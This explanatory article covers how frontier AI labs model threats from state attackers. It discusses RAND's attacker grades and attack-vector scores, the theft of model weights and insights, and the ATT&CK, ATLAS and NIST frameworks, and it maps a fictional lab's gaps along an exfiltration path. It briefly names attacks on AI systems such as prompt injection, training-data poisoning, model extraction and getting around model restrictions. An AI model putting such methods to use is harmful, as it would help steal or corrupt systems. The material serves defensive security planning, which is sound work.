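# How AI labs model the threat from nation-state attackers, and how this shapes their security

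## Threat models, state hackers and what an AI lab has to protect

A threat model sets out what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, how they could do it, and what assumptions the analysis rests on. Security teams draw one up before they choose their defences, because no organisation can guard everything against everyone. For frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, likely attackers now include foreign intelligence services. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies".

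AI labs keep most of their threat models private and only occasionally disclose parts of them. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic, before its stock market listing in November 2026, told the US securities regulator that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff. Outsiders who want a fuller threat model have to rely on published work, such as that of RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

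### How the assumed attacker changes the defence

Suppose a lab keeps the weights of its best model in one file on one server. If the lab expects criminals who try thousands of companies and rob those they can easily break into, ordinary precautions provide a lot of protection. The lab can encrypt the file, install software updates quickly and require a hardware security key at every login, and criminals who are blocked will try another company. RAND ranks defences in five levels to match five grades of attacker, and its second level consists mostly of such measures. RAND warns that this level does not cover employees who turn against the company, although they are among the biggest risks to a system with these defences.

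Now suppose the lab expects that one of its engineers might copy the file for money. Encryption does little to stop this, because the engineer's job includes the right to decrypt. The lab has to cut the number of people with access, and give the rest a software interface that lets them use the weights but not easily copy them. It also has to require a second person's approval for sensitive steps, and have someone watch for odd behaviour.

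The plan changes again when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, although the file to protect is the same as in the first two cases. Such a service may know of a software flaw that no update fixes, so installing updates quickly is no longer enough. RAND's fourth level therefore requires isolating the store of weights, limiting in hardware how fast data can leave it, and protecting the equipment against eavesdropping.

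A threat model depends as much on its assumptions as on the choice of attacker, and the assumptions are easier to miss. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign government is trying to take the weights in secret. RAND says that a lab will have a much harder time if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. A government that can send police to the data centre doesn't need to exploit a software flaw to get the weights.

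### Basic terms

A nation-state actor is an attacker who works for a government or under its direction. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-resourced group, usually state-backed, that pursues a chosen target over months or years. An attack vector is a distinct way of getting closer to a protected asset, such as stealing a password or bribing an employee. Most operations combine several vectors.

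Analysts describe how a group works by its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is the group's goal at a given stage, a technique is the general method it uses to reach that goal, and a procedure is the specific way it carries out the method. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which a stranger with a child regularly turns up at a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee who is also there with a child, and asks about work. The tactic is to collect information, the technique is to befriend someone who has it, and the procedure is to bring a child to the playground and make small talk. A lab that knows the technique, and not just the procedure, can warn its staff about cafés and conferences as well as playgrounds.

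A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. An insider threat is the risk of harm from someone with legitimate access, whether willing, bribed, coerced or planted. The job applicants in Anthropic's filing would become insider threats if the company hired them.

IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a think-tank paper on tampering with AI systems, applies the three classic aims of information security to AI. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Integrity means that data and models remain authentic, free of hidden changes. Availability means that systems work when people need them. A spy who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, though the model may keep running as before. A saboteur can breach integrity by altering the weights without stealing anything.

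### What a lab holds

The assets differ a good deal in size, in where they sit, and in how many people need them:

- Model weights. Whoever holds them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions.
- Algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They exist in code, in documents and in people's heads.
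- Training data, which a lab scrapes from public sources, buys or produces itself.
- Code for training, running and monitoring models. Former employees told The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that anybody at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many company projects.
- Unreleased models, either still in training or in use only inside the company.
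- Customer data, including the documents and questions that businesses and government offices send to a model.

AI labs also have to protect ordinary business information. Amy Kremer, who chairs an advocacy group called Humans First, says in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy can learn what a company is working on and who its partners are without stealing any model. An arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 fits her description. According to The Indian Express, a court filing alleges that an engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room had also looked up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. His lawyer points out that prosecutors have charged him only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

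### Why RAND put the weights first

RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft of weights, and it gives two kinds of reason for that choice.

Weights are valuable because they are the end product of everything that goes into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023, along with a rumoured 10 terabytes or more of training data for GPT-4 and the developers' algorithmic improvements. Reproducing the weights without stealing them would take all of that, whereas a thief needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief might be able to infer the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training, from the weights themselves.

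The other kind of reason concerns what a lab can realistically defend. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a copy in transit is comparatively easy to notice or stop. Many people use the weights, but few need to read the whole file, and a lab can put a copy-resistant interface between the file and its users. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers and researchers must know it to do their work. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the lab never had exclusive control of it.

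Two years later another RAND team, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, complicated the first of these arguments. They agree that stolen weights give an immediate, usable capability, but argue that a stolen insight gives the ability to build better models and carries over from one generation to the next. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every later model of its own more useful. They conclude that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to exploit them.

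The argument for protecting weights first still holds, but in a narrower form. It is mainly that defenders will see results soonest there, because one very large file is easier to secure than a thousand conversations. This does not show that a spy would want the weights most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a state that finds the file well guarded may do better by listening to the people who made it.

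### What a state could gain

The most obvious gain for an attacker is closing a technological gap without paying for the work or waiting for it, which is how Defense One describes the value of American AI research to foreign adversaries. The size of that gain depends on the size of the gap. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. On that measure, stealing an already public model would save a Chinese developer about half a year.

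Stealing an unreleased model could save a country more than stealing a released one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee imagines a model that its developer uses only in-house and that speeds up AI research fivefold. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and perhaps take the lead. If the stolen model gives no such boost, Banerjee thinks the benefit may be modest, especially if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. The fivefold figure is hypothetical, but the argument gives a lab a reason to guard a model at least as closely before release as afterwards.

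A developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. When it serves a model over the internet, it can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, mentions Anthropic's account of a Chinese-speaking group that had used its model Claude to hunt for software flaws and had found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic could not have seen this work if the group had run a stolen copy on its own machines. The thief can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. Banerjee lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the possible uses.

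States want to know how advanced a rival's technology is, even when they cannot copy it. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capability and called such capabilities a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also said nothing about spying on the companies. But he has an obvious defensive reason to find out what they will build next, because he regards these two models as a danger to his country.

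Finally, attackers could sabotage a model. IAPS distinguishes attacks that degrade a model from attacks that make it secretly serve the attacker. Both become more attractive as governments come to depend on AI, which over 60% of US federal employees use daily, according to IAPS.

### How theft by a state differs from theft by criminals

Criminals steal for money, which limits what they will do, because a stolen frontier model is hard to sell. Banerjee supposes that another state might pay $100 million or more for one, but doubts the figure because there are few buyers and free models are close behind. Renting the model to the public looks no better, because the thief would have to compete on price with a developer that has far more hardware. A state doesn't need to sell or rent the model, because it can use it in its own ministries and laboratories.

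A state can also wait for results, because it pays its hackers out of a budget. RAND reports that most APTs persist for years before anyone discovers them. State hackers who break into foreign companies from their own country also have little to fear from the police there. Martin adds that Beijing routinely denies conducting such operations, whatever Western researchers conclude.

RAND warns defenders against assuming they are safe because an attack would cost more than the target is worth. They might estimate that a way of taking control of a computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already owns such a tool can reuse it for much less and can write off failed attempts. State budgets for cyber operations are also large, though hard to pin down. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for the US Department of Defense in 2020, and an alleged $400 million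 to $800 million for North Korea. This money buys methods that other attackers lack. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for criminals and lone insiders but feasible for capable states.

Unlike anonymous criminals, states have to worry about the diplomatic consequences of being exposed. Banerjee thinks this would deter a government from publishing a stolen model or selling access to it. It also gives the government a strong reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that judges the threat by publicly known attacks will therefore underestimate it.

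### Private profit and public risk

A company that considers only its own finances will buy a safeguard if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. In an invented example, a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $500 million, the safeguard saves it $25 million on average, so the lab sensibly declines. If the theft would also do $5 billion of harm to other people, through weapons, cyberattacks or a lost military advantage, the safeguard saves $275 million on average and is well worth its price to society as a whole, but the lab has no commercial reason to count the harm to others.

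RAND argues that where a lab's responsibility extends beyond its own finances, one security team's unusual view of the risk can have effects far outside the company. For that reason, it wants policymakers to be able to discuss the threat model with the labs. IAPS raises a narrower version of this concern about defences against tampering, which it expects market incentives alone to leave underfunded. Those incentives do protect availability, because customers notice when a service is down.

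Five people from inside OpenAI told The Indian Express that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Most of these critics are anonymous. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states, and calls the protection of its technology "a matter of national importance". One of the newspaper's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

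If the benefit is public, the company should not necessarily carry the whole burden. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith calls the labs' capabilities a strategic national asset in private hands. He compares the labs' position with that of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme that Soviet spies penetrated. Unlike the bomb's designers, who worked in the New Mexico desert, AI researchers travel, publish and change jobs. Feith concedes that this openness helps American innovation even as it exposes the labs. He thinks no private company can match a state's capabilities and intelligence, so he wants the government to give the labs classified warnings and help with vetting, and the labs to meet serious security standards in return. Defense One reported that, as of July 2026, the White House had told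 national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one it had ordered for quantum research.

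## Grading state attackers by what they can do

A lab defending itself against foreign states has to decide how large an attack to plan for. An intelligence service might give one target a small team for a few months and another target hundreds of specialists for years. In its 2024 study of model weight theft, RAND therefore graded operations rather than countries or groups, on a scale of five operational capacities from OC1 to OC5. The same attackers can appear at more than one grade. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it tries the same attack on many companies, and as OC3 when it spends months on a single one.

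### The five grades

RAND defines each grade by comparison with a hypothetical team that marks the grade's upper limit. An operation is OC4 if it is more capable than the OC3 team but no more capable than the OC4 team.

| Grade | Team | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
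| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only the insider has access to the target |
| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
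| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and the same state powers |

State attackers fall in the two highest grades, OC4 and OC5. An OC4 team includes hackers, people who recruit informants, and people who break into buildings. RAND places many of the world's intelligence agencies at this grade and estimates that the most capable countries can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that those countries care about most.

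The estimate of 100 a year looks plausible compared with the few public figures. RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an FBI director's statement implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Neither figure shows how many operations would qualify as OC4.

The top grade, OC5, covers more than its title suggests. An operation with 300 people and $50 million is too big for OC4, so it counts as OC5, even though its budget is far below $1 billion and it may not be among its government's highest priorities. RAND says the definitions override the titles and the grades are thresholds on a continuum. A lab that plans for OC4 and dismisses OC5 as a once-in-a-decade event therefore leaves out a broad middle range of state operations.

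### How RAND scored the attackers

To work out what each grade can do, RAND compiled the 38 attack vectors mentioned earlier and sorted them into nine categories:

- Running unauthorised code (4 vectors), for example by exploiting a zero-day.
- Compromising existing credentials (4), such as passwords and encryption keys.
- Undermining the access control system itself (4), for example by breaking its encryption.
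- Bypassing the main security system (3), for example by finding a less secure copy of the data.
- AI-specific attacks (5), such as a prompt that makes the model's server run the attacker's code.
- Nontrivial access to data or networks (3), which includes wiretaps and ways into networks with no outside connection.
- Unauthorised physical access (7), from a planted USB device to a military takeover.
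- Supply chain attacks (3), which go through a supplier's software, equipment or staff.
- Human intelligence (5), such as bribes, extortion and planted job candidates.

For each suggested attack vector, RAND looked for a real attack in which it had worked, and found one for the vast majority. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented on them thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

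The scores come from the 32 people RAND interviewed. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at one. Six were information security specialists from the national security side of government, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

RAND first asked the experts for their own estimates. It then showed them tentative scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rather than arithmetic averages. RAND set aside expert views that the evidence contradicted, such as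 a claim that a method was infeasible for a class of attackers that had already used it several times.

Every vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each grade, which makes 190 scores in all. Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These seven vectors show how differently the scores can rise:

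| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bulk access to zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to networks with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate placement (a spy applies for a job) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
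| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two rows on zero-days show why RAND separates vectors that sound alike. Software that monitors for intruders, or a second layer of defence, may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can also break the monitoring software and then each further layer.

### What a score assumes

Each score is the chance that a single operation succeeds. RAND assumes that the attacker is the most capable in its grade and that the target is an average technology company with only widely available defences, which correspond to SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. If an attack vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence too.

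Success means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. The 5 for social engineering at OC4 means that a state team would very probably trick somebody at an ordinary technology company into doing something that helps, not that the state has an 80% chance of stealing a model. If a theft needed four such steps, each with an independent 80% chance, the whole plan would work about 41% of the time. But a team that fails at one step can often try another vector, which the scores also don't account for.

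The scores are for a weakly defended hypothetical victim, so a lab with better security should expect lower odds than those scores indicate, though it cannot calculate from them how much lower. The scores are more useful for deciding which methods a lab needs to consider at all.

RAND's odds also account for the attacker's willingness to accept the costs and risks. A large army would have little trouble taking over a civilian data centre, so the score of 2 for military takeover at OC5 probably reflects how reluctant a government would be to order one. A lab should therefore reconsider such scores if relations with the attacker's country get worse, even if technical abilities haven't changed.

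### Methods that only states can use

RAND treats a vector scored 1 as likely infeasible for that grade and anything higher as feasible. Its table therefore has nine vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although its text includes only the eight mentioned earlier. The counts match without military takeover, which is feasible only for OC5.

Four of the nine are physical: getting past a building's access controls, breaking into protected hardware, an armed break-in, and military takeover. Two work through people and organisations, by placing the state's own candidate in a job at the lab or using leverage over the whole company. The other three are technical. A state can arrange for a backdoor (a deliberate weakness) in the product that controls access. It can read secrets from a machine's side channels, such as the signals its electronics give off. It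 can also reconstruct a model's weights from its answers, which RAND calls model extraction.

Most of the attack vectors on this list fall outside the daily work of a company's security team, and companies do not need to consider them to defend against criminals. RAND suspects that many companies have not considered them.

The full set of scores also shows how ordinary state operations (OC4) differ from top-priority ones (OC5). A crime syndicate (OC3) can feasibly use 29 of the 38 vectors, and an ordinary state operation can use 37, all except military takeover. Only 13 vectors for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5 score 4 or 5, which means at least a 60% chance of success. An ordinary state operation therefore differs from a crime syndicate mainly in having more methods to try, while a top-priority operation can also expect most of them to work.

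### What happens when attackers try again

A low score for one operation can hide a high risk over many. RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, but leaves the sum to the reader. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail. Take a method with a 5% chance of success, which would have a score of 1 and count as likely infeasible. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 64%. At the top of the same band, where p is 20%, five attempts are enough for a 67% chance.

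This matters most for OC4, because a leading state can run many such operations, although it divides them among many targets. A lab can expect few attempts at OC5, so each operation's odds of success matter more at that level.

The formula exaggerates the risk if the attempts all depend on the same weakness. The probability behind each of RAND's scores includes the chance that the weakness exists at all, and if it does not, trying again does not help the attacker. In the extreme case, 5% of labs have a flaw that always lets the attacker in and the rest do not. Twenty attempts on one lab then have a 5% chance of success, the same as one attempt. In a milder case, half of all labs are immune and each attempt on the others has a 10% chance of success. A single attempt still succeeds 5% of the time on average, but 20 attempts on one lab now succeed about 44% of the time.

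Attempts also influence each other. RAND notes that a state has to ration even a very powerful tool, because each use makes others more likely to discover it. A lab that catches one attempt can close the gap and look harder for the next. But attackers may also learn from a failed attempt how the network is arranged or which employees reply to strangers. If they learn faster than the lab does, the true risk could exceed 64%. The calculation is a good reason not to ignore a vector just because it scores 1, but it is not a forecast of how often a particular lab will lose its weights.

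### How far to trust the grades

RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 can do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. They agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, and they disagreed especially about side channels and bulk access to zero-days. Most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was very uncertain. The scale is therefore least reliable for the attackers and methods that a lab worried about states most needs to understand. A single rounded score also hides the disagreement. A 3 might mean that everyone thought the odds were about even, or that half the experts considered the method easy and the other half nearly impossible.

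Secrecy makes these disputes hard to settle, since most of the best-resourced state operations never become public. A known attack can prove that a method is feasible, but the absence of known attacks is only weak evidence that it isn't. RAND concludes that its assessments may well underestimate states, and there is some support for this in the history of cryptography. Researchers publicly discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, in the late 1980s. It later emerged that IBM had found it as early as 1974, and that the US National Security Agency already knew about it then. An expert who judged the agency by published research in 1980 would have missed this technique. But experts can also overrate a state without being corrected, because outsiders can't check their claims.

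The budgets in RAND's definitions cover only the specific operation, not the tools and access that the attacker's service already has. A lab that estimates a break-in would cost $50 million may therefore still be vulnerable to an OC4 operation, which has a budget of $10 million. Spread over 100 people for a year, that budget comes to $100,000 each, which leaves little beyond their pay, so the team must rely mostly on what its service already has. The service can reuse its tools, so a set that cost $30 million works out at $300,000 per operation over 100 operations. An extreme case is breaking a widely used encryption scheme. RAND expects only a few states to manage this, and at very high cost, but thinks a state that did could easily use the break 10,000 times a year.

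Another problem is that RAND gives each attacker a single grade, although attackers vary in money, skill, numbers, infrastructure and existing access. This is clearest at OC3, which includes both crime syndicates and insiders. A syndicate has experienced hackers but starts outside the company, while a disgruntled researcher may know little about hacking but can already open the files. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap.

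Each score describes the most capable attacker in the grade, so the OC3 scores include both a syndicate's skill with zero-days and an employee's access to the building. Few real attackers would have both. A lab that used these scores to judge the threat from its own staff would overestimate their technical skill, and might spend money on software defences that would be better spent on limiting who can open which files.

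The mixture carries over to the higher grades because RAND defines each grade as including all the abilities of the grades below it, so an OC4 team automatically has the insider's abilities. A real intelligence service would first have to recruit or plant someone. If it had excellent hackers but no agents near San Francisco, which is possible, no single grade would describe it well. RAND tells readers to pick the grade that fits best and adjust their defences wherever the attacker they have in mind differs from it.

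The scores describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change quickly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, so AI tools may already have made some of them feasible for lower grades of attacker.

The definitions have lasted longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused all five without changes when they studied the theft of algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and their list grew to 44 vectors. They judged some of these feasible even for OC1, including attacks through the software supply chain. In the 2024 study of weights, every supply chain vector had a score of 1 for OC1.

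The comparison is rough, because the two teams collected opinions differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked for yes-or-no judgements of feasibility and converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, so a 4 may mean that most experts said yes, rather than that an attack has a 60–80% chance of success. But part of the gap probably comes from the difference between the assets. An amateur who gets into one engineer's laptop through poisoned open-source software may find a valuable idea in the engineer's notes, but would still be far from able to steal terabytes of guarded weights. A lab therefore cannot apply one set of attacker grades to everything it owns.

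## Using attack frameworks to map methods and gaps

A lab that plans for an OC4 operation knows roughly how many people it faces and how much they can spend, but it still has to work out which logins to block and which records to watch. Security teams do this with public frameworks, which split an attack into stages and list the methods attackers use at each one. An AI lab can use Lockheed Martin's kill chain, the ATT&CK and ATLAS databases, and a US government taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

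### The kill chain

Researchers at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, published the kill chain in 2011 to describe intrusions by APTs. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a malicious file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation: the file runs, thanks to a software flaw or somebody's mistake.
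5. Installation: the attacker installs software that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: that software contacts the attacker for orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what he came for, such as copying data.

The attacker needs every stage to work, so a defender who stops any one of them stops the intrusion. The lab will rarely notice the first stage, and it can't see the second, which happens on the attacker's own computers. Suppose it has a 30% chance of noticing each of the other five, independently of the others. The attacker then gets through all five unnoticed 0.7^5 of the time, or about 17%. The lab's odds are worse if detection at all five stages depends on one monitoring system that the attacker can switch off.

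The kill chain fits an outsider who sends malware, but an employee who already has access can go straight to the seventh stage. The kill chain also leaves out much of the detail within that stage, where an intruder may spend months moving from machine to machine before finding anything worth taking.

### ATT&CK

ATT&CK breaks those months down into separate methods. It is a free database maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. A MITRE (2026) announcement describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". Its largest part, Enterprise, covers company networks and cloud services. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques (narrower variants) and 178 groups in Enterprise.

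Each technique has a number. T1021 is Remote Services, and T1021.004 is the variant that uses SSH, a standard tool for logging in to another computer. A group's profile lists the techniques and software that public reports have linked to it.

Individual pieces of software have entries too. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), which MITRE runs with private companies, reproduces the entry for HTTPTroy, a backdoor that lets intruders collect data, receive commands, avoid detection and send data out. According to the entry, investigators have seen HTTPTroy in operations they attribute to North Korean groups, including Kimsuky. Kimsuky has used a separate program to deliver it to victims. The entry cites the report this information comes from.

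ATT&CK doesn't put the tactics in a fixed order, since an intruder may search for passwords, move to another machine and search again. MITRE also changes the tactics from time to time. In April 2026 it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so a lab with a map from 2025 has to redo part of it.

### ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

ATLAS has the same format but covers attacks on AI systems. The May 2026 release had 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a copy of MITRE's data (2026), and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* puts the total at about 170 including sub-techniques. In autumn 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, so the catalogue grew by about half in eight months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates it monthly, so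 any count soon goes out of date.

Most of ATLAS's tactics come from ATT&CK, and CyberDefenders explains the two that don't. AI Model Access covers how close the attacker can get to the model, from sending questions to a public service to holding the weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparations specific to attacking AI, such as training a substitute model to practise on. One ATLAS entry, which the threat-sharing project MISP has copied into its own database, covers physical objects that attackers can buy or make to disrupt a model. Its examples include stickers and T-shirts with patterns that confuse the model, and laser pointers that interfere with its sensors.

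The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that exploit how AI systems learn and respond. The taxonomy does not profile hacker groups. The latest final edition, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a presentation, co-author Vassilev lists three goals: making a model unavailable, causing wrong outputs, and learning private information. The 2025 edition also covers misuse, in which an attacker gets around a model's restrictions, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*.

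A saboteur might be able to plant documents in a lab's training data without ever having seen the model. NIST's taxonomy would classify him by the stage he attacks (training), his goal (wrong outputs), his capabilities (control of part of the data) and his knowledge of the system (little). A lab can use these categories to consider what such an attacker could achieve, even if no one has been caught trying. The taxonomy is less helpful against a thief who copies the weights from a hacked server, because he uses ordinary hacking methods.

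NIST published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. According to the NIST (2026) bulletin, the draft focuses on agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, and includes a new index of attacks on them.

### Mapping a fictional lab

A hypothetical lab called Larkmoor keeps its best model in a weight store attached to a research cluster. All details and numbers for Larkmoor are invented.

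The lab's security team first chooses the groups most likely to attack it. ATT&CK doesn't rank groups by their interest in AI, so the team uses its judgement to pick five state-backed groups that have spied on technology companies or cloud providers. It then lists all 140 techniques in the five profiles and marks the 35 that at least four of the groups share. ATLAS is organised around case studies instead of group profiles, so the team adds any ATLAS technique that could apply to its systems.

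Next, the team marks whether Larkmoor can prevent each technique, detect it or do neither. Version 20 of ATT&CK provides a starting point, with 44 general mitigations for company networks and 703 detection strategies, almost one for every technique and sub-technique. But the detection strategies only describe what to look for, so Larkmoor still has to collect the right records and write its own alerts.

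A long list of techniques doesn't show how an attacker would combine them, so the team also sketches some complete attacks. This one starts with a contractor:

| Step | What the attacker does | Technique | Control | Larkmoor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets a contractor's password with a fake login page | Phishing (T1566) | Hardware security keys | Gap: only employees have keys |
| 2 | Logs in as the contractor | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Logins only from company laptops | Gap: contractors use their own |
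| 3 | Looks up who runs the servers | Account Discovery (T1087) | Alert on unusual searches of the staff directory | Detects |
| 4 | Takes an administrator's credentials from a shared computer | OS Credential Dumping (T1003) | Alert when a program reads stored credentials | Detects |
| 5 | Connects to the research cluster | Remote Services: SSH (T1021.004) | A second person approves each connection | Prevents |
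| 6 | Reads the weight file | Data from Local System (T1005) | An interface that lets programs use the weights but not copy them | Gap: researchers' programs open the file directly |
| 7 | Sends the file out | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (ATLAS) | Egress limit | Gap: an alarm but no limit |

The team then ranks the gaps. Those at steps 6 and 7 matter more than the phishing gap, even though all five groups use phishing. Larkmoor has sketched two other attacks that don't need a fake login page, one through a poisoned software package and one by a dishonest researcher. In all three attacks, the attacker has to read the file and get it out of the building. CTID's Top ATT&CK Techniques project, which appears in its *2025 Impact Report*, ranks techniques by how common they are, how many attacks have to pass through them, and how much a defender can do about them.

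Larkmoor should also consider how quickly and easily it can make each fix. It can give its 60 contractors security keys within a week, while a new interface to the weights will take months and annoy the researchers. It should hand out the keys now, even though they are not the most important fix.

Finally, the team tests the map. It can start by testing single techniques with Atomic Red Team, a free collection of small tests. Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026) describes a new way to see which ATT&CK techniques have no test yet. For AI systems, Cunningham and Dotter describe early test scripts for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads. MITRE also evaluates commercial security products against simulated attackers. The MITRE (2025) round included state-sponsored espionage and, for the first time, an attack on cloud systems. A good result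 shows what a product can do, but a customer may have set it up differently.

Larkmoor also needs a full exercise, in which hired hackers start with a contractor's account and try to reach the weights. They succeed because two rows that looked safe on the map are actually gaps. At step 4 they use a tool that the alert was not written to catch, and at step 5 they find a backup account that connects to the cluster without anyone's approval.

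### Why a covered technique can still get through

The failure at step 4 is common. A technique such as credential dumping can be carried out in many ways. If there are ten and Larkmoor's alert detects one, the team can truthfully mark the technique as detected while missing the other nine. Sundar (2026), who directs research at CTID, points to a case study of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques hid gaps of this kind.

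Other techniques are hard to detect because they look like normal work. Larkmoor's engineers use SSH all day, and the attacker at step 2 has a contractor's real password. An alert on every such login would give the security team too many false alarms. The team needs context, such as whether this contractor has logged in at three in the morning or connected to that server before.

The percentage of attack techniques a lab covers is a poor measure of its security, because the lab could raise it by writing weak alerts for 50 rare techniques without making itself any harder to steal from. It would learn more by recording which versions of each important technique it has tested, and when.

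### Methods missing from the catalogues

ATT&CK can include a method only after someone has caught an attacker using it and published the details. Investigators first reported HTTPTroy in October 2025, and MITRE added it in the April 2026 release. CTID notes that ATT&CK gets a new major version twice a year, so some delay is built in.

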